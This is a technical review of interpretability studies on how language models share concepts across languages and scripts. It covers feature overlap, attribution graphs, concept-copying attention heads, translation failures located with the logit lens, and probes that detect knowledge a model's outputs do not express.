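Here h is the representation, a contains one number per feature (its *activation*), and f sets low values to zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Training rewards an accurate copy of h and penalises active features, so most activations are zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses autoencoders on the open model Gemma-3-27B with 16,384 features per layer, of which about 10 to 20 are active at a time.

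A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward network from its input, so its features stand for steps in the computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

m(j) ≈ Σ W(i→j) · a(i) + b(j), summed over layers i ≤ j

Here m(j) is the output of the feed-forward network in layer j, and a(i) contains the activations of the features that read from layer i.

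To measure how much two texts share, researchers usually compare their sets of active features:

overlap = (features active for both texts) / (features active for either text)

Suppose "book" activates a feature for BOOK and one for English, while "livre" activates the same BOOK feature and one for French. The words share only one of the three active features, so their overlap is 1/3 even though the model fully shares the concept. It is therefore more useful to compare the overlap with that of unrelated texts than with a perfect score of 1.

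Serbian allows an unusually clean test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 sentences in both scripts across five Gemma 3 models. The average overlap was 0.58 between the two versions of a sentence and 0.28 between unrelated sentences. The difference grew with model size, from 0.50 against 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.65 against 0.21 in the largest.

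The larger study of Gemma-3-27B used 300 sentences and also varied the wording and the language:

| Texts compared | What they share | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Language, wording, meaning | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Language, script, meaning | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Script, meaning | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Meaning | 0.39 |
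| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | None of these | 0.13 |

If the two sets of active features are equally large, an overlap of 0.39 means that each text shares about 56% of its features with the other. That is a lot for two sentences in different languages and scripts, although translations tend to keep the same names and numbers.

Other studies found that script matters more. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that, in Gemma-2-2B, the features associated with a language in its usual script overlap little with those associated with the same language in Latin letters. But the researchers selected these features for their link to a language, so they are the ones least likely to represent shared concepts. Text in Latin letters is also rare in the training data for many languages, though not for Serbian. *The Latin Substrate*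 (2026) reports that a probe can identify the script almost perfectly in later layers. The features for different scripts could still overlap heavily, since a few features are enough to mark the script.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Overlap doesn't show what the shared features do. To investigate this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The answers are "large", "grand" and 大.

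They first built a *replacement model*, in which a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features stands in for Claude's feed-forward networks. They then drew an *attribution graph* for each prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They removed the weak contributions and grouped related features by hand. The three graphs have much the same structure:

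1. At "small", "petit" or 小, features for small size become active.
2. At the end of the prompt, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers.
3. Together, these lead to features for large size, which promote words for "large" in several languages.
4. Meanwhile, other features detect the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in French text. They lead to features that select the word in that language.

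Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed weak contributions. So Claude activates many of the same features in each language but doesn't rely on them equally. Both counts include only features that already looked multilingual, so they don't measure what share of all the features involved is common to the three languages.

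The stronger evidence comes from swapping features in Claude itself:

| Part swapped | Where | Change | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | End of the prompt, middle layers | Antonym features replaced with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | The word for "small", early layers | Size features replaced with heat features | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
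| Language | End of the prompt, first few layers | Language features replaced with those of another language | The word for "large" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This test goes further than moving a noun between translation prompts, because Claude also has to apply an operation to the concept.

The swaps don't show how language-neutral the shared features are, because they would also work if Claude represented the concept in a mostly English way in all three languages. Inserting features from a Chinese prompt into the English one would have usefully tested the other direction. The synonym features also needed six times their normal activation, far outside the range Claude uses. The three languages did respond similarly, with the swap beginning to work at about four times the normal level in each.

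Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output. The features for large size often have a stronger direct effect on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones. English quotation marks promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise inhibit it.

### Overlap by layer, model size and text length

To find out whether this example was typical, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations written by Claude, and compared which features were active in each version. They counted a feature as active if it responded anywhere in a paragraph, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while the languages shared more of the features in the middle layers. This fits the three-stage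 account, and the evidence doesn't depend on reading the middle layers as words.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference is particularly large between Chinese and either English or French, which don't share an alphabet with Chinese. But a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of size from differences in their training.

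In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that overlap also increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might activate more features by accident, or Claude might build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads. To test these explanations, they compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences, which are about as long as the first. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences when the paragraphs were translations, and less when they were unrelated. Accidental activations would not produce this pattern, so a fuller representation is the more likely explanation. They present the result as preliminary.

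When a test uses single words, such as "book" and "livre", a low overlap may partly reflect how little context the model has, so researchers should not compare it with the overlap for whole paragraphs.

### Where the output language comes from

Claude's developers have not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the shared features depend on how much English is in that data. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%, the point at which all five languages have equal shares. The main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

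For each feature, they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it, turned the counts into shares p(ℓ), and calculated

multilingual score = −Σ p(ℓ) × log p(ℓ) / log 5

A feature scores 1 if it activates equally often in all five languages and 0 if it activates only in French. A feature scores 0.48 if 80% of the sequences that activate it are in English and 5% are in each of the other four languages.

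In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. A model trained without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English or a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call these features a fundamental property of the architecture, but that goes beyond their evidence, because their four-layer models lacked the pattern and every model that had it was trained on several languages at once with a shared vocabulary.

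The score also doesn't show what a feature represents. A feature for commas or years could score close to 1 without representing any concept that a translation test examines.

The output language depended mainly on a small set of features in the late layers. Some of these were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. The right word usually reached the top only after further changes, so these features only partly control the output language.

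In Claude, by contrast, changing features in the first few layers was enough to change the language. The two results are consistent because Harrasse and colleagues found that the late features get their information about language from early features and from the tokens, so changing either early or late features can change the language. They also found fewer of these very active features for dominant languages, which they take as a sign that English is the default.

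In ordinary use, models sometimes switch language in the middle of an answer, and these errors suggest a similar division. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a 2026 study of such switches, attributes multilingual writing to two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and one that represents the meaning.

### Attention heads that copy concepts

Transcoders replace only the feed-forward networks, but attention has to bring the concept from the word to the end of the prompt. Each attention layer consists of several *heads*, which move information separately. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word rather than its next token. Their test works as follows for "waxwing", a bird whose name the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing":

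1. Give the model some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w".
2. Save each head's output at the position just before the second "w".
3. Prepare another prompt in which the first half contains different random tokens, so "waxwing" no longer appears in it.
4. Insert one head's saved output and measure how much more likely "ax" becomes after "w".

concept-copying score = average of [ P(second token | head's output inserted) − P(second token) ]

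A head that makes "ax" more likely probably carries the whole word, because a head that copies only the next token would supply "w", which the prompt already contains.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the heads with the highest scores by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. Llama-2-7B became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens had the opposite effect. With 32 of those disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. The effects of disabling the two kinds of heads were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9B.

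To test whether the concept heads are tied to a language, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with about 80 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads. The heads' outputs thus transfer the concept without the source prompt's output language, whereas copying the whole representation at the end of that prompt would also transfer Italian as the output language.

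Another group, called *function vector heads*, carries information about the task. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but did not change the concept. The two groups overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest score for copying concepts was also the top function vector head.

Information about a task can carry over between languages. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added up the average outputs of 20 such heads while Qwen3-8B read solved examples of emotion labelling, and inserted the resulting vector into prompts without examples. A vector from German examples raised the F1 score on German text from 16.9% to 41.9%, while vectors from English and Chinese examples raised it to 44.1% and 41.3%. Much of the gain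 may come from indicating what kind of answer to give, so the result is better evidence for shared task information than for shared emotion concepts.

### Is language a separate direction?

If a model keeps concept and language apart, the difference between "book" and "livre" should be about the same as that between "dog" and "chien". Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested this in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with four Germanic and four Romance languages, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words:

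d(English→French) = average of [ u(French word) − u(English word) ]

Here u is a word's row in the unembedding matrix. They compared two such directions with an adjusted inner product:

⟨d, d′⟩ = dᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · d′

Σ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which words vary a lot, as whitening does. Under this measure, independent properties should be roughly at right angles to each other.

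For most language pairs, words not used to calculate the direction also differed along it. The signal was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Directions for pairs that had no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, but this is common in spaces with many dimensions, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge. The exceptions are more informative because they followed the similarity of the languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text, while the direction from male to female words did not.

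Some of this leftover structure comes from surface form. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns. A "language direction" can therefore include spelling conventions as well as the language itself.

Marinov and colleagues also found that the four languages of a family form the corners of a tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to a direction for the whole family. The tetrahedron itself is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because almost any four points form one. Mixed groups of two Germanic and two Romance languages would have been a good control. With the same words throughout, English→French plus French→Spanish equals English→Spanish, so at most seven of the 28 directions between the eight languages are independent.

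Adding a language direction to a representation made words in that language more likely, but gave little control over the text the models generated. The study mainly compares languages with each other and includes only three properties unrelated to language, so it provides limited evidence that language is separate from concepts in general.

### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and often have a language model write the label. If most of those texts are English, a label such as "diseases" may describe only what the feature does in English.

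Karne tested such labels in Gemma-3-27B, using features that were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence:

| Version | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
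| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian, although its label, "Olympic athletes", doesn't mention language or script.

The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of the selection, because every feature had to respond to English and Russian but didn't have to respond to Serbian. The selection is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because the Russian sentences were in Cyrillic, which should, if anything, have favoured Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that Cyrillic Serbian is the rarest of these forms in the training data. But a feature's failure to respond doesn't prove that the model lost the content. A more general feature may have represented it instead, and Karne checked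 only the last token of each sentence.

A label can also be too specific. A feature labelled "books" may respond to anything about reading. A feature for BOOK should respond to "livre" and 书, but not to "journal" or to "livre" when it means a pound. Similarly, a feature labelled "pizza" may respond to the spelling that English and French share. Harrasse and colleagues describe Arabic features that connect "qalb" (heart) with an older sense of "change", and credit the model with recovering a deep historical relation. But Arabic normally writes the word for "heart" and the verb "to turn" with the same three letters, so the features may just track the spelling.

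Overlap figures also depend on technical choices. A feature with an activation of 0.12 in one language and 0.09 in another counts as shared if the threshold is 0.05, but not if it is 0.1. Karne's two studies found overlaps of 0.65 and 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts in Gemma-3-27B. The studies used different thresholds, layers, sentences and numbers of features, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

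Training can also split one concept between several features. If one feature responds to BOOK mostly in English and another mostly in Chinese, the measured overlap between the languages will be low even if later layers treat the two features alike. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the sharing they detect as a lower bound.

### How far to trust the replacement model

A replacement model only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues add *error nodes* to the graph to account for the difference, but can't interpret them. They also copy the attention patterns from Claude without explaining them. In the antonym example, the antonym features seem to act on the features for large size by changing what attention heads attend to, so the graph can't show how this central step works. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts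 they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

Cross-layer transcoders may also represent a chain of several steps as a sum of direct ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this can happen in a small artificial model whose workings are known, and that the penalty on active features can encourage it. A graph could therefore show a direct path from "petit" to "large" through shared features when the model first went through an English representation of "small". The swaps in Claude confirm that the features affect the answer, but they don't rule out this intermediate step.

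Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because its weights are not public. But several groups have rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Some of these tools use a separate transcoder for each layer, and these transcoders can't skip steps by writing directly to later layers. If they gave the same graph for the antonym prompts as transcoders that can, the direct path would be more credible.

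## Telling a missing concept from a missing word

When a model gives a wrong translation, it may not have recognised the concept, or it may have recognised it but failed to produce the right word. Suppose it has to translate Spanish "gata" (a female cat) into Marathi, where the expected word is मांजर, and it writes something else. If the model didn't recognise CAT, translating the Spanish into English first might help. If it did, it would make more sense to let it answer in English and have a separate system translate that into Marathi, or to retrain the layers that produce the output.

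Bafna and colleagues call the second case *translation failure*. Their translation barrier hypothesis is that such failures account for much of the poor text that models write in low-resource languages.

### The share of failures that are translation failures

To separate the two cases, they look for the right concept in the middle layers, in whatever language it appears:

1. Ask the model to translate a word x and to respond with a single word. The instruction is always in English.
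2. Apply the logit lens to the layers before the last one, and take the most likely token as each layer's answer.
3. Set m(x) to 1 if any of these answers is an accepted word for the concept in any language except the source language, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Set f(x) to 1 if the final output is an accepted word in the target language, and to 0 otherwise.

The share of failures that are translation failures is then

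share = Σ [ m(x) − f(x) ] / (number of words with f(x) = 0)

Here is an invented case with 100 Spanish words to translate into Marathi:

| Right concept in a middle layer? | Right Marathi word at the end? | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| No | No | 20 |

The middle layers succeed on 80 words and the final output on 20, so the share of failures that count as missing words is (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%. The other 25% count as missing concepts.

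The formula slightly understates the share of translation failures when a correctly translated word has no match in any middle layer, because each such word contributes −1 to the sum. If this happened for two of the 20 correctly translated words, the share would drop to 58 / 80 = 72.5%, although 60 of the 80 failures (75%) would still be translation failures. This rarely matters, because about 92% of the right answers from both tested models had already appeared in a middle layer in another language.

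Words of several tokens are harder to read with the logit lens. After each token, Bafna and colleagues add the final layer's output to the prompt and apply the lens again, so a middle layer's next token always continues the final layer's text. In a translation from Hindi to Turkish, this produced 동물lar, the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. A middle layer may never complete a word that takes three tokens, which adds to the lens's bias towards English.

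### Results for Spanish, Hindi and Telugu

Bafna and colleagues tested Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 400 words, with three source languages and 36 target languages. Both models officially support Spanish and Hindi but not Telugu. Eleven of the target languages, including Marathi, have no official support in either model.

Translation failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. The share reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi with Llama-3.1. When the target was French, correct French answers replaced correct answers in other languages over the last few layers. The correct answers in other languages also disappeared when the target was Marathi, but few correct Marathi words replaced them.

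The source language made a large difference. These are averages over all target languages:

| Source language | Right concept in a middle layer, Aya-23 | Share of translation failures, Aya-23 | Share of translation failures, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya-23 doesn't form the right concept for most of the Telugu words, so it fails even when the target language is French. Llama-3.1 forms the right concept in a middle layer for many more of them (69.4%), although neither model's developers list Telugu as a supported language.

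Telugu also explains why the overall figure is lower for Aya-23. When the source was Spanish or Hindi and the target was any language except English, translation failures made up more than half of the failures in every pair for Aya-23 and in 90% of pairs for Llama-3.1. Those pairs are 70 of the 108, or 65%, which is Aya-23's overall figure. So the lower figure doesn't mean that Aya-23 is better at finding words. English targets are an exception because correct English answers appear early and remain until the end, which leaves little to translate.

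The right answers in the middle layers were in many languages. English accounted for 30.7% of them in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1, and most of the others were in high-resource languages. When Llama-3.1 or Aya-23 translated Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, a middle layer gave the Vietnamese word "chậm". The mix of languages was similar for every target language until about the last four layers. The exact percentages depend on the word lists, which accept 7.5 words per concept in English and only one in Chinese.

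Bafna and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B on four language pairs. It found the right concept about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but produced the right word more often. The share of translation failures therefore fell, though it remained high. This suggests that a larger model mainly gets better at finding the word, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

### Finding the concept also depends on the target

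The target language affects how often Aya-23 finds the right concept in its middle layers. Its success rate there differed by 32.9 percentage points between Spanish to English and Spanish to Amharic. It also differed by 12 points between Hindi to English and Hindi to Japanese, even though the model supports both targets. If the model found the concept before dealing with the target language, the target should make no difference. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the two stages are not fully separate, and that a model with no translation failures would still do worse in low-resource languages.

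The scoring may cause some of this difference, because answers in the target language also count as finding the concept. The late layers move towards the target language, so they have more chances to match a listed word when the target is English, which has a long word list, than when it is Amharic, which has one accepted word per concept. Both comparisons also involve English, which already has an advantage in the middle layers. Comparing two other target languages with equally long word lists would be a better test.

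### One attempt against many

The measure is much more lenient on the middle layers than on the final output. Bafna and colleagues mainly examined the last ten layers, so the model has about nine chances to show the concept before the final layer. In each of those layers, a word in any of 35 languages can count. When the source is Spanish, the average word lists for those languages add up to about 200 accepted words per concept, although some are spelled the same in several languages. The final output is checked only once, and in Marathi it has to match one of 2.3 words on average.

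Some translation failures are therefore probably good translations that aren't on the list. Aya-23's share for Spanish to Catalan was 82.3%, which is surprisingly high for two such similar languages, but the Catalan list has only 1.4 accepted words per concept.

The middle layers can also seem to have found a concept when they have only copied the source word. The method excludes Spanish answers when the source is Spanish, but a copied "gata" can still count as a correct answer because it is also the Portuguese word for a female cat. Copying is a common error, at least early in training. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, and at the peak more than half of its translation errors were copies. Spanish shares many more spellings with the other languages than Hindi does, which might partly explain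 why Spanish has a higher share of translation failures.

The logit lens may also miss concepts that a model's middle layers contain. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found tasks on which adding a vector to a model's early layers led to the right answers, although the logit lens showed almost none of them.

The simplest control would give the model one attempt in each language. For each Spanish word that a model failed to translate into Marathi, researchers could check whether it translated the word correctly into English. If it did, the model understood the word, and there is no need to search its middle layers for a match. Bafna and colleagues could do this with the answers they already have, since English was one of their target languages. The result would be an upper limit on how often the model had found the concept but not the Marathi word, because it might find a concept more easily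 when it has to answer in English.

A second control would measure accidental matches by scoring the middle-layer answers for CAT against the word lists for an unrelated concept. Marathi speakers would also have to check the rejected answers.

In the invented case, suppose the speakers accept 10 of the 60 supposed translation failures, and 15 of the remaining 50 turn out to be copies or accidents. That leaves 70 failures in total, of which 35 are translation failures, so the share of translation failures drops from 75% to 50%.

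Later work uses only parts of these controls. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) compares translation into and out of English for words from more than 2,700 languages, with one answer per prompt. It tests six models, including Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models translated better into English than out of it, which supports the idea that they understand many words they can't produce. In one example, a model asked for the Basque word for "win" gave the Spanish word "ganar".

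However, the scoring still favours understanding, because it accepts dictionary synonyms for English answers but not for answers in other languages. For instance, the only Basque answer shown for "win" is "aurrea hartu", which is closer to "get ahead". The usual word is "irabazi". Chang and Bafna also report averages for whole languages and don't check individual failures against a model's middle layers.

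Two other studies suggest that a single attempt can understate what a model can write. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) averaged up to ten responses to each question and found that the difference between languages shrank with more responses. Because averaging reduces random differences, this means some of the original gap was random.

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching to the wrong language. A wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language ranked in the top three 99.29% of the time. That token didn't necessarily belong to the right word. Even so, a fair comparison with the middle layers should also consider the final layer's second- and third-ranked tokens.

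Trinley and colleagues applied a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches in the middle layers, while Bafna and colleagues accepted the most likely token however low its probability was.

The Telugu results are the best evidence that generous scoring doesn't explain everything. Aya-23's middle layers had just as many chances to match when the source was Telugu, but they succeeded on only 25.3% of words, so accidental matches alone are unlikely to produce 84.6% for Spanish. The difference between Spanish and Telugu is probably real, and many translation failures probably do occur. The exact shares are less reliable, particularly for targets with short word lists.

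### Which layers set the output language

If a model has the concept but not the word, the layers that choose the output language are an obvious place to look for the fault. Several studies found that this choice happens in the later layers. In Körner and Matveev's model, words for a concept in different languages had similar scores until about the last third of the layers, where the word in the right language scored higher. In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, the choice between closely related target languages came 71% of the way through the layers in Gemma-3-4B, 75% in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Qwen3.5-9B.

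*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen-3-32B, which has 64 layers. The logit lens decoded mostly English until about layer 55, even when the whole prompt was in another language. The representations of English prompts and their translations also began to diverge around that layer.

The early layers also affect which language a model answers in. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) added language vectors to all layers of Qwen2.5 to keep its answers in the right language, then left out one layer at a time. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 did the most damage, followed by layers 22 to 27. In Claude, too, changing features in the first few layers was enough to change the language. A plausible explanation is that the early layers detect which language the prompt requires and the late layers produce words in that language. If so, a wrong-language answer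 could come from an error in either the early or the late layers.

Researchers can also locate a language signal without being able to use it to control the output. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Gemma-3-4B linked to the language of the source run or the target run. Changing these features left the share of English outputs at 0% to 5%, whereas copying the full representation raised it to between 76% and 97%. For closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, 50 features captured more than 90% of the difference between the two runs, but changing the identified features still didn't switch the language.

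To test the role of different layers, Körner and Matveev's team took the middle layers from a version of their model about halfway through training and put them between the first and last layers of the finished model. This combined model reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy, so the middle layers were nearly ready long before the whole model could translate well.

Earlier layers may also have been part of the problem. In the first half of training, replacing the first and middle layers with their finished versions worked about as well as replacing the first and last ones. Any combination that included the finished first layers helped somewhat. Those layers influence whether the model copies, so some apparent translation failures may begin well before the output stage.

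### What tuning the late layers changes

Tamo and colleagues distinguish answering correctly in the wrong language from answering incorrectly in the right one. The first failure was severe in Qwen-3-32B. When the instructions and questions of a knowledge test were entirely in Spanish, the model got 76.33% of the questions right but responded in Spanish only 0.31% of the time.

They then trained only its last few layers (the paper gives both two and three as the best number) on 2,500 examples about business subjects, with the reasoning written in the language of the question. The trained layers contain about 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters. The table shows the results on other subjects when the instructions were in English and the question was in one of five other languages:

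| Layers trained | Response in the question's language | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.35% | 60.5% |
| Last few | 99.62% | 74.4% |
| All | 99.87% | 78.8% |
| Random selection | 98.30% | 1.67% |

Training the last layers was enough to fix the language of the responses. The 8.35% figure exaggerates the original problem, since it is reasonable to answer English instructions in English, but that doesn't explain the results for prompts written entirely in Spanish.

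The experiment is weaker evidence that only the last layers control the language. Training randomly selected layers also made the model respond in the question's language, but destroyed its ability to answer. Training an equally large block of early layers would have been a more informative comparison. Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers' representations of the prompts stayed the same after training, but this was guaranteed because those layers were frozen.

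The results also don't show that such training would help with Marathi. Qwen-3-32B has already learned plenty of Spanish words and only has to output them. A model that writes "cat" or the Hindi word when asked for Marathi may have learned मांजर but answered in the wrong language, or it may never have learned that word. Bafna and colleagues count both as translation failures. A small amount of training on the last layers could fix the first problem, but the second would require text that contains the missing word. Missing words are probably more common in low-resource languages than in the languages in this experiment, which are all widely used.

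Training on facts gives some evidence that models can learn to express knowledge they already have. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) give an example in which OLMo-2-7B's late layers ranked "London" highly when the right answer was the Spanish "Londres". They trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions in 12 languages, rewarding each right answer and adding a bonus when the answers in all 12 were right. They then tested it on different facts, without answer options. Accuracy rose from 24.6% to 33.0% in seven of the training languages and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten languages not used in this training.

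Because the researchers removed overlapping facts from the test, the model can't have learned these answers directly from the training questions. Ordinary supervised training on the same material changed the two averages by only 1.3 and −0.3 points. But English accuracy also improved, so part of the gain may come from the model getting better at answering questions in general. The evidence that the model had the right answer in English and failed to translate it comes from only two examples, one in Spanish and one in Chinese.

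More parallel text doesn't always help either. When von Rad and colleagues trained the original model further on translated talks, its accuracy on the same test fell by 7.5 points in the training languages and 5.0 in the others. They think the extra training disrupted how the model generates answers, since its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) addresses the two failures separately, without retraining the model. One added vector helps the model recall the fact in English, and another helps it translate a correct English answer that already appears in the middle layers. Together they raised accuracy by 19.04 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language with the lowest initial accuracy. The combined figure doesn't show how much each vector contributed, so some of the gain may come from facts the model would otherwise have failed to recall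 even in English.

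## Testing whether a model knows more than it says

When a model mistranslates a word, the right word may still have the second-highest probability in its output. The claim that a model knows more than it says is stronger than this, and it has two versions. The first is that the model's representations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. The second is that the representations hold content that no available word expresses. Evidence for the first version from these experiments doesn't support the second, because the right answers are ordinary words and names.

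### One scale for internal and external knowledge

To compare a probe with a model's output, researchers need to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by counting how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K measures external knowledge when the score comes from output probabilities and internal knowledge when it comes from representations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score does.

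The three external scores are the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). P(True) is the probability that the model replies "correct" rather than "incorrect" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's representation of the question and answer together.

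One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
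| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three and ties with "BMW Group", and the tie doesn't count, while "Volvo" scores higher than two. Only the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

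However, the probe scores every answer below 0.5, so it would label all six as wrong if it judged each one separately. K depends only on the order of the scores. A perfect K therefore shows that the probe scores the right answers above the others, but doesn't show that anything inside the model marks them as right.

### Answers that a model never wrote

The study used about 1,700 English questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered every question once by choosing the most likely token at each step and 1,000 times by random sampling. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the answer listed in the dataset was not among the samples, so the researchers added it.

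The probe had the highest average K for every model and subject. It beat the best external score by 40% on average (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). These are relative differences, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was always the best external score. It did especially well in Llama, which could often recognise a right answer that it was unlikely to write, and this is why Llama's gap is small.

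For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also required that no attempt gave the right answer in different words, the figure was 7.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers. This raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the dataset's answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A perfect choice among the sampled answers alone would have reached 44.3%, so the models wrote many right answers that the probe did not select.

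### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

To limit what the probe could learn from its own training examples, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was an answer in the test, or vice versa. Halving the training data had little effect on the probe's performance.

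They also trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one the same model had produced at a more random setting. If the training data had mixed known and unknown facts, the probe might have learned only to detect whether the model knows the subject. Here it had to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is also what K measures.

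These precautions make it unlikely that the probe learned the tested facts in training, but it could still have learned which answers tend to be right. The same record label or manufacturer can be the answer to many questions, and the researchers describe a filter for repeated questions but none for repeated answers. This shortcut can't explain the whole result, because the probe also beat the external scores on questions about spouses, where the shortcut would help little.

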